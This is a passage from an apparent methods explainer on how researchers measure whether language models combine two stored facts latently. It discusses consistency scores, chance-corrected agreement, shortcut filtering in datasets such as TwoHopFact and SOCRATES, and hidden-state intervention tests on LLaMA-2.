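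Like the rate of matching answers, these distances need a baseline. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared the labels that language models and people gave to speeches. The total variation distance between a group of models and people was 0.49, only slightly more than the 0.45 between two groups of people. For pairs of prompts, the baseline again comes from rewording the one-hop prompt.

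Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, turn that comparison into a statistical test. (This is a different Yang from the one behind the consistency score.) They studied what happens when a researcher changes one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender in a medical question. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the gender, but also in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Applied to the composed prompt, their method takes a difference for each item $k$:

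$$\Delta_k = d(p_k, q_k) - d(p_k, p'_k)$$

Here $d$ is a divergence and $p'_k$ is the distribution after a reworded one-hop prompt. We can then use a paired t-test to check whether the average of $\Delta_k$ is above zero, which would mean that describing the singer changes the output more than rewording does. The rewording should change about as many tokens as the description does, because bigger edits tend to cause bigger changes in the output.

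Yang, Levy and colleagues found divergences much better at detecting effects than the rate at which answers change. For example, a divergence picks up a drop in the top answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.85 even when the answer stays the same. With enough items, however, the test can detect a difference too small to matter, so reporting how often the top answers match is also useful.

All the distribution-based scores need the model's probabilities, but some providers return them only for the most likely tokens, or not at all. The top tokens may be enough. In the high-divergence cases that *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* examined, the top 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the divergence, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the top 20, 50 or 100 tokens from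 each distribution, merges the two lists, and rescales each distribution to sum to one over the merged list. This method still requires the probability of every token on the merged list after both prompts, even if the token ranks low after one of them. Rescaling can also hide a difference if the model puts half its probability outside the list after one prompt and hardly any after the other.

### When the first token is not the answer

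The consistency score compares the distributions for only the first token after each prompt, which may be just part of the answer. If the model completes one prompt with "University of Michigan" and the other with "University of California", both distributions peak at "University" and the score is high.

Such collisions are common in relations that researchers often use. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, counted them in a dataset with 47 relations. Of the distinct answers to questions about people's mothers, 61% shared a first token with another answer, as did 58% of those about fathers and 45% of those about universities. OLMo-3-7B, the model they studied, gave "University" as its next token for 54 of 91 people. In TwoHopFact, the answer is someone's mother or father in 5,312 pairs, about 12% of the total. TwoHopFact's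 collision rates may differ, since they depend on the names in the dataset and on how the model splits them into tokens.

Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers. A partial fix that takes less computation is to add the shared words to both prompts, so that they end in "attended the university named University of", and compare what comes next. It helps to first count how often different answers begin with the same token, because in some datasets later tokens add little. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found no significant difference between measuring the Jensen-Shannon divergence at the prompt and measuring it at the answer label. The paper attributes this to short labels, which meant that the first token dominated both measurements.

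Chat models pose a different problem because they may not start with the answer. If a model opens every reply with "The", a consistency score computed from the first token will be excellent even for pairs of prompts that the model goes on to answer differently. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on a set of school maths problems. When the experimenters forced it to start with less likely tokens, it solved the problems almost as often. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented instruction-tuned models' written answers to multiple-choice questions, and warned about topics on which a model is likely to refuse.

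The prompt can be written to make the answer come first. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, put ten worked examples before each question so that the model would continue in the same short format. Balesni and colleagues told the model to reply with a single noun phrase and no reasoning. In either case, checking the most likely tokens for a few dozen items will show whether they are names.

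### When one answer has several names

Aliases cause the reverse error. Suppose the model prefers "United States" after the one-hop prompt and "America" after the composed prompt. These are the same answer, but the distributions peak at different tokens, so every score in the table would show disagreement.

Scoring the whole answer does not solve this. The probability of an answer $a$ made up of tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

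$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{j} P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

When an answer has several names, the model gives each one its own probability, so the answer's total is split among them. Holtzman, West and colleagues named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* (2021), using "computer" and "PC" as an example. If a model gives 0.30 to "United States", 0.25 to "USA" and 0.35 to "Canada", then "Canada" ranks first even though the United States has 0.55 in total. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), if the researcher lists one name per answer, this cannot happen as long as all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two listed names. If only "United States" and "Canada" are listed here, the gap is 0.05 and "USA" alone has 0.25, so the condition is not met.

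Holtzman and colleagues compensate by adjusting each name's probability for how likely the name is in that kind of task to begin with. For stored facts, it may be simpler to add up the probabilities of all the accepted names, as long as none of them begins with another. The probability of the tokens in "Lula" already includes the cases in which the model goes on to write "Lula Mae Hardaway", so adding the longer name would count those cases twice.

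Another option is to let the model write its answers and compare the text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, a follow-up to the study that introduced the consistency score, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) checked each completion against every alias that Wikidata lists for the correct answer. They converted everything to lower case, removed accents and articles, replaced punctuation with spaces, and marked a completion correct if it contained any alias as whole words. Because the alias lists contained errors, they dropped single-fact questions that every open model failed.

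Some completions passed this check but still had to be thrown out. Asked for a national anthem, some models wrote a numbered list of three anthems, one of them correct. Others wrote out the intermediate step by naming the country before its anthem.

The alias method is designed to check whether an answer is correct. To detect shared mistakes, the researcher also needs aliases for the wrong answers, so that two spellings of the same wrong name count as a match. Balesni and colleagues instead had GPT-4o grade the answers, with instructions to ignore differences in style, grammar and punctuation. The same approach could compare a model's two answers directly, without a list of aliases, though the grader will make some mistakes.

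### Does a high score show that the model used the fact?

Yang and colleagues say the consistency score approximates how much the model uses its knowledge of the intermediate entity. To support this, they ran an experiment on LLaMA-2 7B in which they put hints before the two-hop prompt and scored its consistency with the usual one-hop prompt.

| Hint before the composed prompt | What the model still has to do | Average score |
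|---|---|---|
| None | Identify the singer and recall his mother | Lowest |
| The singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder. | Recall his mother | Highest |
| The hint above, then: The mother of Stevie Wonder is named Lula. | Copy the answer | In between |

They had predicted that the score would be higher when the model had to recall the mother than when it could copy her name. Accuracy would presumably have been higher when it could copy the name, since copying is the easiest of the three tasks. The experiment therefore supports the limited but useful claim that the score reflects how close the two-hop answer is to the model's own one-hop answer, rather than to the correct one.

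A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that after the one-hop prompt the model gives 0.3 to "Lula" and 0.7 to a wrong name. If the hint contains the answer, the model copies it and gives "Lula" 0.99, for a consistency score of −2.21. If the hint only identifies the singer and the model relies on its faulty memory, the distributions after the two prompts are identical and the score is −0.61.

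It is harder to conclude that the model uses the fact. Yang and colleagues call the evidence indirect. The experiment shows that the score tends to be high when the model probably has to use the fact. A researcher with a high score wants to know the converse, whether a high score means the model is probably using the fact, and the experiment doesn't show that.

The low average for the bare composed prompt is also ambiguous. Without a hint, the model may fail to identify the singer, or it may identify him but fail to recall his mother. It may also give the same answer as before with less confidence, which lowers the score through the entropy terms. Separate averages for entropy and divergence would have helped distinguish these causes.

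A more basic limitation is that every score in this section depends only on the two outputs, so none can detect a memorised link that happens to give the same probabilities. Correcting for chance agreement removes some lucky matches, but not those produced by memorised links.

Models seem to reach correct answers by different routes. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside Llama 3 3B while it correctly answered two-step questions. When it gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not show up at all. The name may have been present in a form that their method could not detect, but in either case the difference was not visible in the model's answers.

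## Excluding matches that come from memory or guessing

Guesses and memorised links can both make a model's two answers match. Guessing is easier to allow for, because we can estimate how often two guesses would agree.

### Correcting for chance agreement

Suppose that a model has no idea where any author was born. When a prompt calls for a country, it answers "United States" half the time and names each of ten other countries 5% of the time. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the other worked examples below.) Two independent guesses then agree with probability

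$$0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.05^2 = 0.275.$$

If the composed and one-hop prompts get the same answer on 60% of items, that is less impressive than it sounds. The usual correction takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.60 - 0.275}{1 - 0.275} \approx 0.45.$$

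Under a strong assumption, this figure is the share of items on which the model uses what it knows. Suppose the model uses its knowledge on a share $u$ of the items, always gives matching answers there, and guesses on the rest. Then $p_o = u + (1-u)p_e$, and solving for $u$ gives $\kappa$, so the model would have used what it knows on about 45% of the items. But $u$ also includes items where the answers match for any other reason besides guessing, such as memorisation.

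A model's guessing habits aren't known in advance, so $p_e$ has to be estimated from its answers. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version of the correction, multiplies the share of composed prompts answered "United States" by the share of one-hop prompts answered the same way, does this for every other answer, and adds the products. It makes sense to calculate this separately for each relation, since guesses about countries agree far more often than guesses about mothers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that several other coefficients use the same formula but calculate chance agreement differently.

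The choice of chance correction can change the direction of a result. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compares four systems that checked company filings for debt covenants under two rules about document scope. For all six pairs of systems, switching rules raised Cohen's kappa but lowered another coefficient, Gwet's AC1. The two moved in opposite directions only because their chance terms differ, and neither changed by more than 0.016 for any pair. Even so, the disagreement is a good reason to report raw agreement next to any corrected figure.

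A bigger problem is the assumption that the two guesses are independent. If the program always picks the most likely token, a model with the preferences above will output "United States" every time, and its two answers will match on 100% of items. Kappa is then undefined, because $p_e$ is also 1.

Guesses can also follow cues in the prompts. One TwoHopFact item begins "The spouse of Vladimir Pyshnenko was born in the country of", and its one-hop prompt names Natalya Meshcheryakova instead. Both names suggest Russia. A model could answer "Russia" twice without knowing that the two are married or where either was born. Kappa would count this as agreement beyond chance, because it corrects only for how common "Russia" is across the whole set.

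### How much a single match is worth

For a single item, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model used the intermediate entity. Assume that this probability is 30% before we see the answers, and that a model that uses the entity gives matching answers 60% of the time. If $g$ is the probability of a match without use, then

$$P(\text{use}\mid\text{match}) = \frac{0.3\times 0.6}{0.3\times 0.6 + 0.7\,g}.$$

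| What we know about the match | $g$ | Probability of use |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the answers agree | 27.5% | 48% |
| Both answers are "United States" | 50% | 34% |
| Both answers are the same less common country | 5% | 84% |
| Both answers are the same rare mistake | 1% | 96% |

The first row averages over all the answers the model might have given. If we know that the shared answer is "United States", the probability is barely above 30%, because a guess on the composed prompt would give that answer half the time. A researcher who records only whether the answers matched loses this information.

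### Shared mistakes

A match on a rare correct answer is usually weaker evidence than a match on an equally rare mistake, because the model may have memorized the correct answer to the two-hop prompt. Text about "Superstition" may well mention Lula, which raises $g$ even if the model would never guess her name. If both prompts produce the same wrong name, the two-hop answer is more likely to have taken the error from whatever the model stores about Stevie Wonder.

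An inherited error could still come from a memorised link. A single inaccurate article might mention the song, the singer and the wrong mother together, and a model trained on it could learn the error both as a fact about Wonder and as a fact about the song. If such articles raise $g$ from 1% to 10%, the probability of use falls from 96% to 72%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on where the error came from, which researchers seldom know.

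Errors on the first hop can be more informative. The model that takes "Superstition" for a Michael Jackson song answers "Katherine". To give that answer from memory, it would have to have memorised a link between the song and the mother of someone who did not record it. This pattern also suggests that the model identifies a singer as an intermediate step, whereas a shared mistake about Wonder's mother suggests only that it uses the stored fact.

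The score for inherited errors uses only the items on which both completions are wrong. It is the share of those items on which the two wrong answers match, corrected for chance in the same way. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), which compares the errors of two systems on the same inputs, calls this measure "misclassification agreement". If both completions are wrong on 40 items and give the same wrong answer on 22 of them, the share is 55%. If chance would produce 20%, the corrected score is $(0.55-0.20)/(1-0.20) \approx 0.44$. With only 40 items, the 55% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and a capable model may make even fewer mistakes. The test works best on little-known entities, so its result may not carry over to famous ones.

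The chance level is hard to set because some wrong answers are much more likely than others. Philip K. Dick was born in Chicago but grew up mostly in Berkeley, and a model might associate both his name and his novels with Berkeley. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time.

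Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, deal with this by setting a baseline for each question. They wanted to know which of 38 models fail in the same way, so for each pair they used the wrong answers of the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to that question coincide. The idea also suits pairs of prompts. If other models give $N$ wrong answers to an item and $n_x$ of these are the answer $x$, the baseline is

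$$b = \frac{\sum_x n_x(n_x-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose that twenty other models get Dick's birthplace wrong. Twelve answer "Berkeley", five answer "San Francisco", and the other three each give a different answer. Then $b = 0.40$, and a shared mistake on this item is weak evidence. If all twenty had given different answers, $b$ would be zero. If the other models' errors also come from stored facts, the baseline will be too high and the test will be too conservative.

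Like the scores in the previous section, these corrections cannot detect memorised links. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* shows the same limit in a statistical model that tried to infer the correct labels from the outputs of four systems. The model rated every system highly because it could not distinguish an error that all four shared from a correct answer. To detect memorised links, a researcher has to change the prompts or examine the training text.

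### Prompts that give away their answers

TwoHopFact was one of the first large datasets for this test, and Yang and colleagues did not design it to exclude shortcuts. Their published examples, including the Levanov and Somalia items mentioned earlier, show several ways to reach the answer without the intermediate entity.

| What the composed prompt asks for | Intermediate entity | Answer | Possible shortcut |
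|---|---|---|---|
| The founder of the organisation that Vasily Levanov leads | Visual Organization | Vasily Levanov | Copy the name |
| The country where the president of Somalia was born | Mohamed Abdullahi Mohamed | Somalia | Copy the country |
| The country of the city where Aichi Shukutoku University has its headquarters | Nagakute | Japan | Recognise a Japanese name |
| The author of the novel with Shere Khan as its main character | *The Jungle Book* | Rudyard Kipling | Recall that Shere Khan is Kipling's character |

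In the Levanov item, only the composed prompt contains the answer. A model that knows who founded Visual Organization will answer the one-hop prompt from memory, and it can complete the composed prompt by copying. The two answers then match even if the model does not know which organisation Levanov leads. The Somalia item works the same way, and copying should succeed on most of the 36 items of that type, since presidents are usually born in the country they lead.

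Copying is easy to catch by comparing names. The cases in the last two rows are harder to catch, because you can't tell from the prompt that "Shere Khan" and "Kipling" often appear together. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, looked for such shortcuts by rephrasing prompts and masking parts of them to see whether a model could still predict the answer. They distinguish between a model memorising the whole statement, associating the answer with the wording of the question, and associating it with the head entity.

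For "Superstition", masked prompts might look like this:

| Prompt | What it means if the model still says "Lula" |
|---|---|
| The mother of the singer is named | "Lula" is a default answer to this kind of question |
| The mother of "Superstition" is named | The title and the word "mother" are enough |

The second result is ambiguous. A model might take "the mother of 'Superstition'" to mean the mother of its singer, identify Wonder and recall who his mother is. The masked prompt would then have triggered the process the researcher wanted to rule out.

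Of the 4,728 two-hop items for LLaMA-2 7B, Yang, Sun and colleagues put 1,878 (40%) in the shortcut group and only 328 (7%) in the latent reasoning group. Across the eight models they tested, the shortcut share ranged from 35% to 47% and the latent reasoning share from 6% to 10%. The remaining items, around half, met neither set of criteria, so the absence of a detected shortcut does not show that a model reasoned. Their test for latent reasoning also required the model to name the intermediate entity when it wrote out its steps. This shows that the model can reach the answer through that entity, but it may use a different method when it answers directly.

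### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

SOCRATES, the dataset from the second study by Yang's group (revised May 2025), is the most thorough attempt to build two-hop questions without shortcuts. One of its 7,232 questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues use this question to illustrate both kinds of shortcut. The model may have often seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together in training, since she is American, or it may guess a common answer.

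They first chose relations that give writers little reason to mention the head and the answer together. For example, a writer has little reason to mention an actress with the host of the Olympics held in her birth year, but fictional characters are almost always mentioned with their authors. They also removed items in which a partial match between names could give away the answer.

Next they searched about 4.8 billion documents for each pair of head and answer and dropped the item if the two appeared together in any of them. This strict rule excludes a pair even if the document doesn't describe how the two are connected, because the model might still have learned to associate them. The filter is meant to remove questions like the one that illustrates the problem, and it would almost certainly exclude that question's pair, Scarlett Johansson and the United States.

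A search cannot detect guesses, so the researchers also ran the prompts with the head entity removed. Without Scarlett Johansson, the question is about the host of the Summer Olympics in an unspecified year, and "the United States" is a good guess because no country has hosted them more often. If a model gets the right answer without the head entity, its success on the full question is weak evidence that it used the head entity. This check is conservative because it may also exclude some successes that involved reasoning.

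The last step is to exclude the responses, mentioned earlier, in which the model writes out the intermediate entity before its answer.

The main measure is latent composability, the share of composed prompts that a model answers correctly among those whose two single facts it knows:

$$\frac{\text{items with both single facts and the composed answer correct}}{\text{items with both single facts correct}}$$

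This measure is narrower than agreement. Every success is a match between the two-hop and one-hop answers, but matching wrong answers don't count because the model has to get both facts right. SOCRATES and the inherited-error test therefore cover different items, and a researcher can use both.

Researchers can adapt the same checks to matches by running each composed prompt without its head entity and comparing the result with the one-hop answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the two agree, the match on the full prompt is weak evidence that the model used what it knows. The comparison also shows whether a shared mistake is just the model's default answer to that kind of question.

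### What happened to the scores

Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 41 models. GPT-4o combined the facts correctly only 7.6% of the time when it had to answer at once (its "latent composability"), compared with 92.8% when it could write out its steps. Lack of knowledge cannot explain a gap that large, because GPT-4o had the facts and could combine them in writing.

Scores varied greatly by type of question, which the average doesn't show. The best models reached 84.5% when the intermediate entity was a country but only 5.7% when it was a year. The researchers also found signs of the intermediate answer inside the models more often for the types with higher scores.

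An overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. At those two rates, a test with 10% country questions and 90% year questions would average 13.6%, and an even split would average 45.1%. Neither average would describe how the model handles either type, so a low overall score on SOCRATES does not show that a match on a country question is probably a fluke.

Without the controls, measured composability could be about three times as high. The researchers also applied their criteria to an earlier dataset and found 85% of it open to shortcuts, though a model doesn't necessarily use an available shortcut. For example, a model may know both that Kipling created Shere Khan and that Shere Khan is in *The Jungle Book*, and its answer doesn't show which fact it relied on.

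Pan and colleagues conclude from the threefold drop that much of the apparent reasoning ability is "illusory". They may be right, but some of the excluded items may have been easier to reason about as well as easier to memorise. The remaining pairs, which never appear together in billions of documents, tend to involve less famous people and less common answers. A model may know these facts well enough to answer the single questions but recall them too weakly to combine them.

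Seeing two facts in the same document may help a model combine them, as well as giving it a way to answer without combining them. Balesni and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that models trained on two invented facts could combine them if both had appeared in the same document, but not if they had appeared in separate ones. Comparing filtered and unfiltered items that are equally well known and of the same type would give a fairer estimate of the role of shortcuts.

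### The limits of searching a substitute corpus

The developers of models such as GPT-4o do not publish their training data, so the researchers searched the 4.8 billion documents as a substitute. A pair missing from these documents may still be in the real training data, for example in a licensed book or on a web page that the public collections left out. Developers may also have trained newer models on text written after the search.

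A search for the two listed names together can miss documents that link the head entity to the answer, because a document may refer to the head entity by a nickname, write the answer in another language or use a pronoun. The search also finds many pairs that appear together by accident in long lists, and a model may have learned nothing from those.

Balesni and colleagues think the difficulty of filtering text on this scale makes it hard to draw strong conclusions about memorisation. They used invented facts instead, which rule out memorisation but have other problems. For ordinary facts, passing the filter makes a memorised link much less likely but doesn't exclude it. In the terms of the earlier table, the filter lowers $g$ by an unknown amount.

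### Newer tests for shortcuts

Another approach is to write questions that nobody would have had reason to answer before. Greenblatt does this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium, which is 37. Hardly any text will connect rubidium with Roger Martin du Gard, the 1937 winner, so a memorised link is unlikely even without a corpus search to check.

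Greenblatt also chose templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time, and applied the same rule to the intermediate values. Another precaution, useful for any pair of prompts, is to avoid descriptions that are nearly names. "The 17th US president" is such a common way to refer to Andrew Johnson that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him, which makes a question about his birthday closer to one hop than two.

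Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions correctly without filler numbers, and adding them raised its score to 60%. Many of these questions have a number or a year as the intermediate answer, the type on which models did worst in SOCRATES. The two datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but GPT-4o's 7.6% clearly doesn't show what newer models can do. Correct answers are also harder to attribute to guessing or memory when the questions are this arbitrary.

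Shortcuts remain common even when the facts are in the prompt. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models questions along with documents that contained the evidence for each step, then deleted the evidence for one step and asked again. On three standard benchmarks, the deletion stopped the models from finding the answer to only 17% to 27% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Deleting irrelevant text of similar length hardly changed accuracy, so the models were sensitive to the evidence when they needed it. For most questions they didn't need it, because they could recall the answer, find it by a shorter path through the documents or pick it up from a surface cue.

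Tao and colleagues then rebuilt one benchmark with invented names and added false trails, each leading to a specific wrong answer. For instance, a question about a manuscript by a man's son came with a similar set of facts about his nephew. On the new version, deleting the evidence for a step prevented a correct answer 94% of the time on average. When the models had all the evidence but still answered incorrectly, 64% to 70% of their answers were the endpoint of a false trail. An answer that matches one of these endpoints shows which step the model got wrong.

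*ImplicitHop* (2026) suggests how much memory can contribute. It tests DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. When the prompt gave all the facts of a six-step chain under invented names, Kimi answered 29% correctly and the other two did no better than chance. With real names, accuracy ranged from 36% to 71%. The real names may have allowed shortcuts, or the models may have legitimately used what they knew about the intermediate entities to keep track of the chain. The same models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory alone, although they knew every fact. These scores are well above GPT-4o's on SOCRATES, but because the same filters weren't applied, we can't tell from them how much latent reasoning has improved.

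Filtering out memorised answers, even perfectly, would not show how widely a model can combine facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on text about a set of people and kept some of them out of every passage that combined facts. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy. They could answer new composed questions about people who had appeared in the combined passages, but not about those who had been kept out. The researchers tried nine ways of presenting the combined facts, and none helped with the people who had been kept out.

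The correct answers were not memorised, because the questions were new, but they depended on how those particular people had appeared in the training text. Karmim and colleagues suggest that latent reasoning requires this exposure. That may be too strong for large models, since Balesni and colleagues found that these could often combine one invented fact with one learned in pretraining. Still, searching the training text for the head and the answer together would not detect this dependence. The search can show that "Superstition" and Lula never appear together, even though the text contains many other sentences about the parents of people who sang well-known songs.

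## Testing whether stronger recall of the intermediate entity raises agreement

Yang and colleagues changed a hidden state inside the model and checked whether the consistency score rose or fell, because the score alone, whether high or low, does not show how a model reached its answer.

If a model answers the composed prompt by recalling Stevie Wonder, making its hidden state represent him more strongly should bring its answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him. If it relies on a memorised link, the same change should have no systematic effect. In principle, this test can detect a route through the singer even when another route contributes more to the final answer.

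### The entity recall score

The test needs a measure of how strongly a hidden state points to the singer. Yang and colleagues apply the logit lens at the last token of the description, "the singer of 'Superstition'". Let $x$ be the hidden state there after layer $l$, and let $W_U$ be the matrix that converts a hidden state into a number for every token in the vocabulary. The entity recall score is

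$$R(x) = \log\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)\,W_U\big)_{e_2^{(0)}}$$

LayerNorm rescales the state, as the model does before producing its output, and softmax turns the numbers into probabilities. The subscript selects $e_2^{(0)}$, the first token of the intermediate entity's name, here "Stevie". A probability of 1% gives a score of −4.6, and 0.1% gives −6.9.

The score can be low even when the model has identified the singer. After the last layer, the score is the log probability that the next token is "Stevie", but "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" would naturally continue with "is". Yang and colleagues test only whether the score is higher in one condition than in another.

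Like the consistency score, the entity recall score covers only the first token. The University of Mumbai and the University of Birmingham are both intermediate entities in TwoHopFact. Because both names start with "University", the score for either one measures how strongly the state indicates universities in general.

To check the measure, Yang and colleagues used appositives, which are names placed after a description to say who it refers to, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". They added a comma after the description and tested whether raising the entity recall score also made "Stevie" more likely as the next word. In LLaMA-2 7B, it did so more often than chance in most middle and late layers. The score therefore tracks something that helps the model name the singer. But the second hop requires the model to look up the singer's mother rather than name him, and the appositive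 check doesn't test whether the hidden state helps with that.

### The first hop: changing the description

The first test is whether the description raises recall of the intermediate entity. Yang and colleagues compared each composed prompt with an altered version and measured recall of the same person in both.

| Prompt | Description | Entity whose recall they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the singer of "Superstition" | Stevie Wonder |
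| Head entity swapped | the singer of "Thriller" | Stevie Wonder |
| Relation swapped | a plagiarist of "Superstition" | Stevie Wonder |

The first hop counts as a success if recall is higher in the original. Chance is 0.5.

When the song is swapped, the original prompt may score higher only because its title makes "Stevie" more likely, whatever the prompt asks about the song. Swapping the relation keeps the title in both prompts, so a higher score for the original should reflect the words "the singer of". LLaMA-2 7B succeeded less often on this stricter test, with a rate of 0.63 compared with 0.71 for swapping the song.

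Some of the substitute relations have problems. One changes "the country led by president Ali Bongo Ondimba" to "the country where Ali Bongo Ondimba is not the president". A model that handles "not" badly may point to Gabon equally strongly in both cases, which would hide a successful first hop. Another replaces the developer of a video game with "a critic of" the game. The original prompt may then favor the developer's name merely because it calls for a company. The first error would understate recall and the second would overstate it, and nobody knows which is larger.

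### The second hop: moving the hidden state

The second test asks whether higher recall raises consistency. Neither score is a function of the other, but both depend on the hidden state $x$, so Yang and colleagues change $x$. They calculate the gradient of the entity recall score, which is the direction in which a small change to the state raises recall fastest, and move the state along it:

$$\hat{x}(\alpha) = x + \alpha\,\nabla R(x)$$

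The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. The remaining layers then run on the changed state, giving a new distribution for the composed prompt and a new consistency score $C$. The one-hop distribution stays the same. If the derivative of $C$ with respect to $\alpha$ is positive at $\alpha = 0$, a tiny push towards "Stevie" raises consistency, and the second hop counts as a success.

The chain rule gives this derivative a simple form:

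$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,C\big(\hat{x}(\alpha)\big)\Big|_{\alpha=0} = \nabla C(x)\cdot\nabla R(x)$$

The dot product of the two gradients is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, and the angle between them is equally likely to be above or below 90 degrees, so the probability of a positive result by chance is again 0.5. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with a model with random parameters.

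The product is also symmetric, so moving the state to raise consistency and then measuring the change in recall would give the same number. A positive result therefore shows that some change to the state raises both scores, but not that higher recall causes higher consistency.

Nor does the push change recall of the singer alone. If $w_i$ is the column of $W_U$ for token $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that the logit lens gives that token, the gradient with respect to the rescaled state is

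$$w_{\text{Stevie}} - \sum_i p_i\,w_i.$$

The push moves the state towards the output vector for "Stevie" and away from the average output vector of the tokens that are currently likely. Some of the effect on consistency may come from the movement away from that average.

### Results for LLaMA-2

Yang and colleagues ran both tests on three LLaMA-2 models. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded at the best layer.

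| Model | First hop, head entity swapped | First hop, relation swapped | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 13B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 70B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The first hop improved with model size, but the second did not. The researchers suggested that this might explain an earlier finding that the compositionality gap did not shrink as models grew. That gap is the share of cases in which a model knows both facts but fails the composed question. These results are from 2024 and cover one family of models. Newer models answer far more two-hop questions without writing out the steps, so the second hop's failure to improve with size was not a lasting limit.

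A success rate of 0.64 does not mean that recall matters for 64% of prompts, because the test also succeeds half the time when there is no effect. Suppose that the push has a real positive effect on a share $u$ of prompts, a real negative effect on a share $d$, and no effect on the rest, where the sign is a coin flip. The success rate is then

$$f = u + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u-d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u - d = 2f - 1.$$

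For $f = 0.64$, positive effects outnumber negative ones by 28 percentage points. The true share of positive effects is therefore between 28% and 64%. For the 70B model, it is between 22% and 61%.

Success rates also vary widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. In the second-hop test, 10 of the 52 types in TwoHopFact had a success rate above 0.8 with the 7B model, 7 with the 13B model and 5 with the 70B model. Only two types did so with all three. One is about the president of a country described by its national anthem, and has only 38 prompts. The other is about the founder of a person's undergraduate university. Many university names presumably begin with "University", so it's hard to say what a higher consistency score shows about any particular university.

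### Do the two hops work together?

Yang and colleagues counted a prompt as evidence of latent two-hop reasoning if it passed both tests at the same layer. For the 7B model, the share of prompts that did so reached 0.46 with the head entity swapped and 0.38 with the relation swapped. They compared these figures with a chance level of 0.25, the rate expected if each test were an independent coin flip.

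That comparison is too generous, because the separate tests had already shown that neither hop was at chance. If the hops succeeded independently, their peak rates alone would give

$$0.71 \times 0.64 \approx 0.45 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.63 \times 0.64 \approx 0.40.$$

The observed figures are almost the same, so the joint result adds little to the two separate results, and the difference from 0.25 is not evidence that the hops are connected.

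This calculation is only rough, because the peaks come from different layers. With the head entity swapped, the first hop peaks at layer 31, the last of the model's 32 layers (counting from zero). The second-hop test cannot run there because no later layer can use that state, and the second hop peaks at layer 30. If the hops were independent, the value at any single layer would be at most 0.45, and probably lower. The observed 0.46 may therefore reflect a real association between the hops, although rounding could explain so small a difference. With the relation swapped, the first hop peaks at layer 20. The observed value is 0.38 and the maximum under independence is 0.40, so it is again unclear whether the hops are associated.

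A better comparison would use the success rates from one layer at a time:

$$P(\text{both hops}) - P(\text{first hop})\,P(\text{second hop})$$

It would also treat each type of question separately, because pooling types can create an association that exists in none of them. Suppose both hops succeed 90% of the time for one type of question, while for another type the first hop succeeds 50% of the time and the second 40%. If the hops are independent within each type, both succeed on 81% of the first type and 20% of the second. With equal numbers of each type, both hops succeed on 50.5% of all questions, but multiplying the pooled rates for the two hops (70% and 65%) gives 45.5%.

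Independence would not refute latent reasoning, because a model can identify the singer and use that information on the same prompt without the two successes being correlated across prompts. But independence does affect how to interpret the trend with model size. With the relation swapped, the joint figure rose from 0.38 at 7B to 0.43 at 70B, which Yang and colleagues took as a sign that larger models may do better at two-hop reasoning. Over the same range, the product of the two peak rates rose from 0.40 to 0.46, entirely because the first-hop rate increased.

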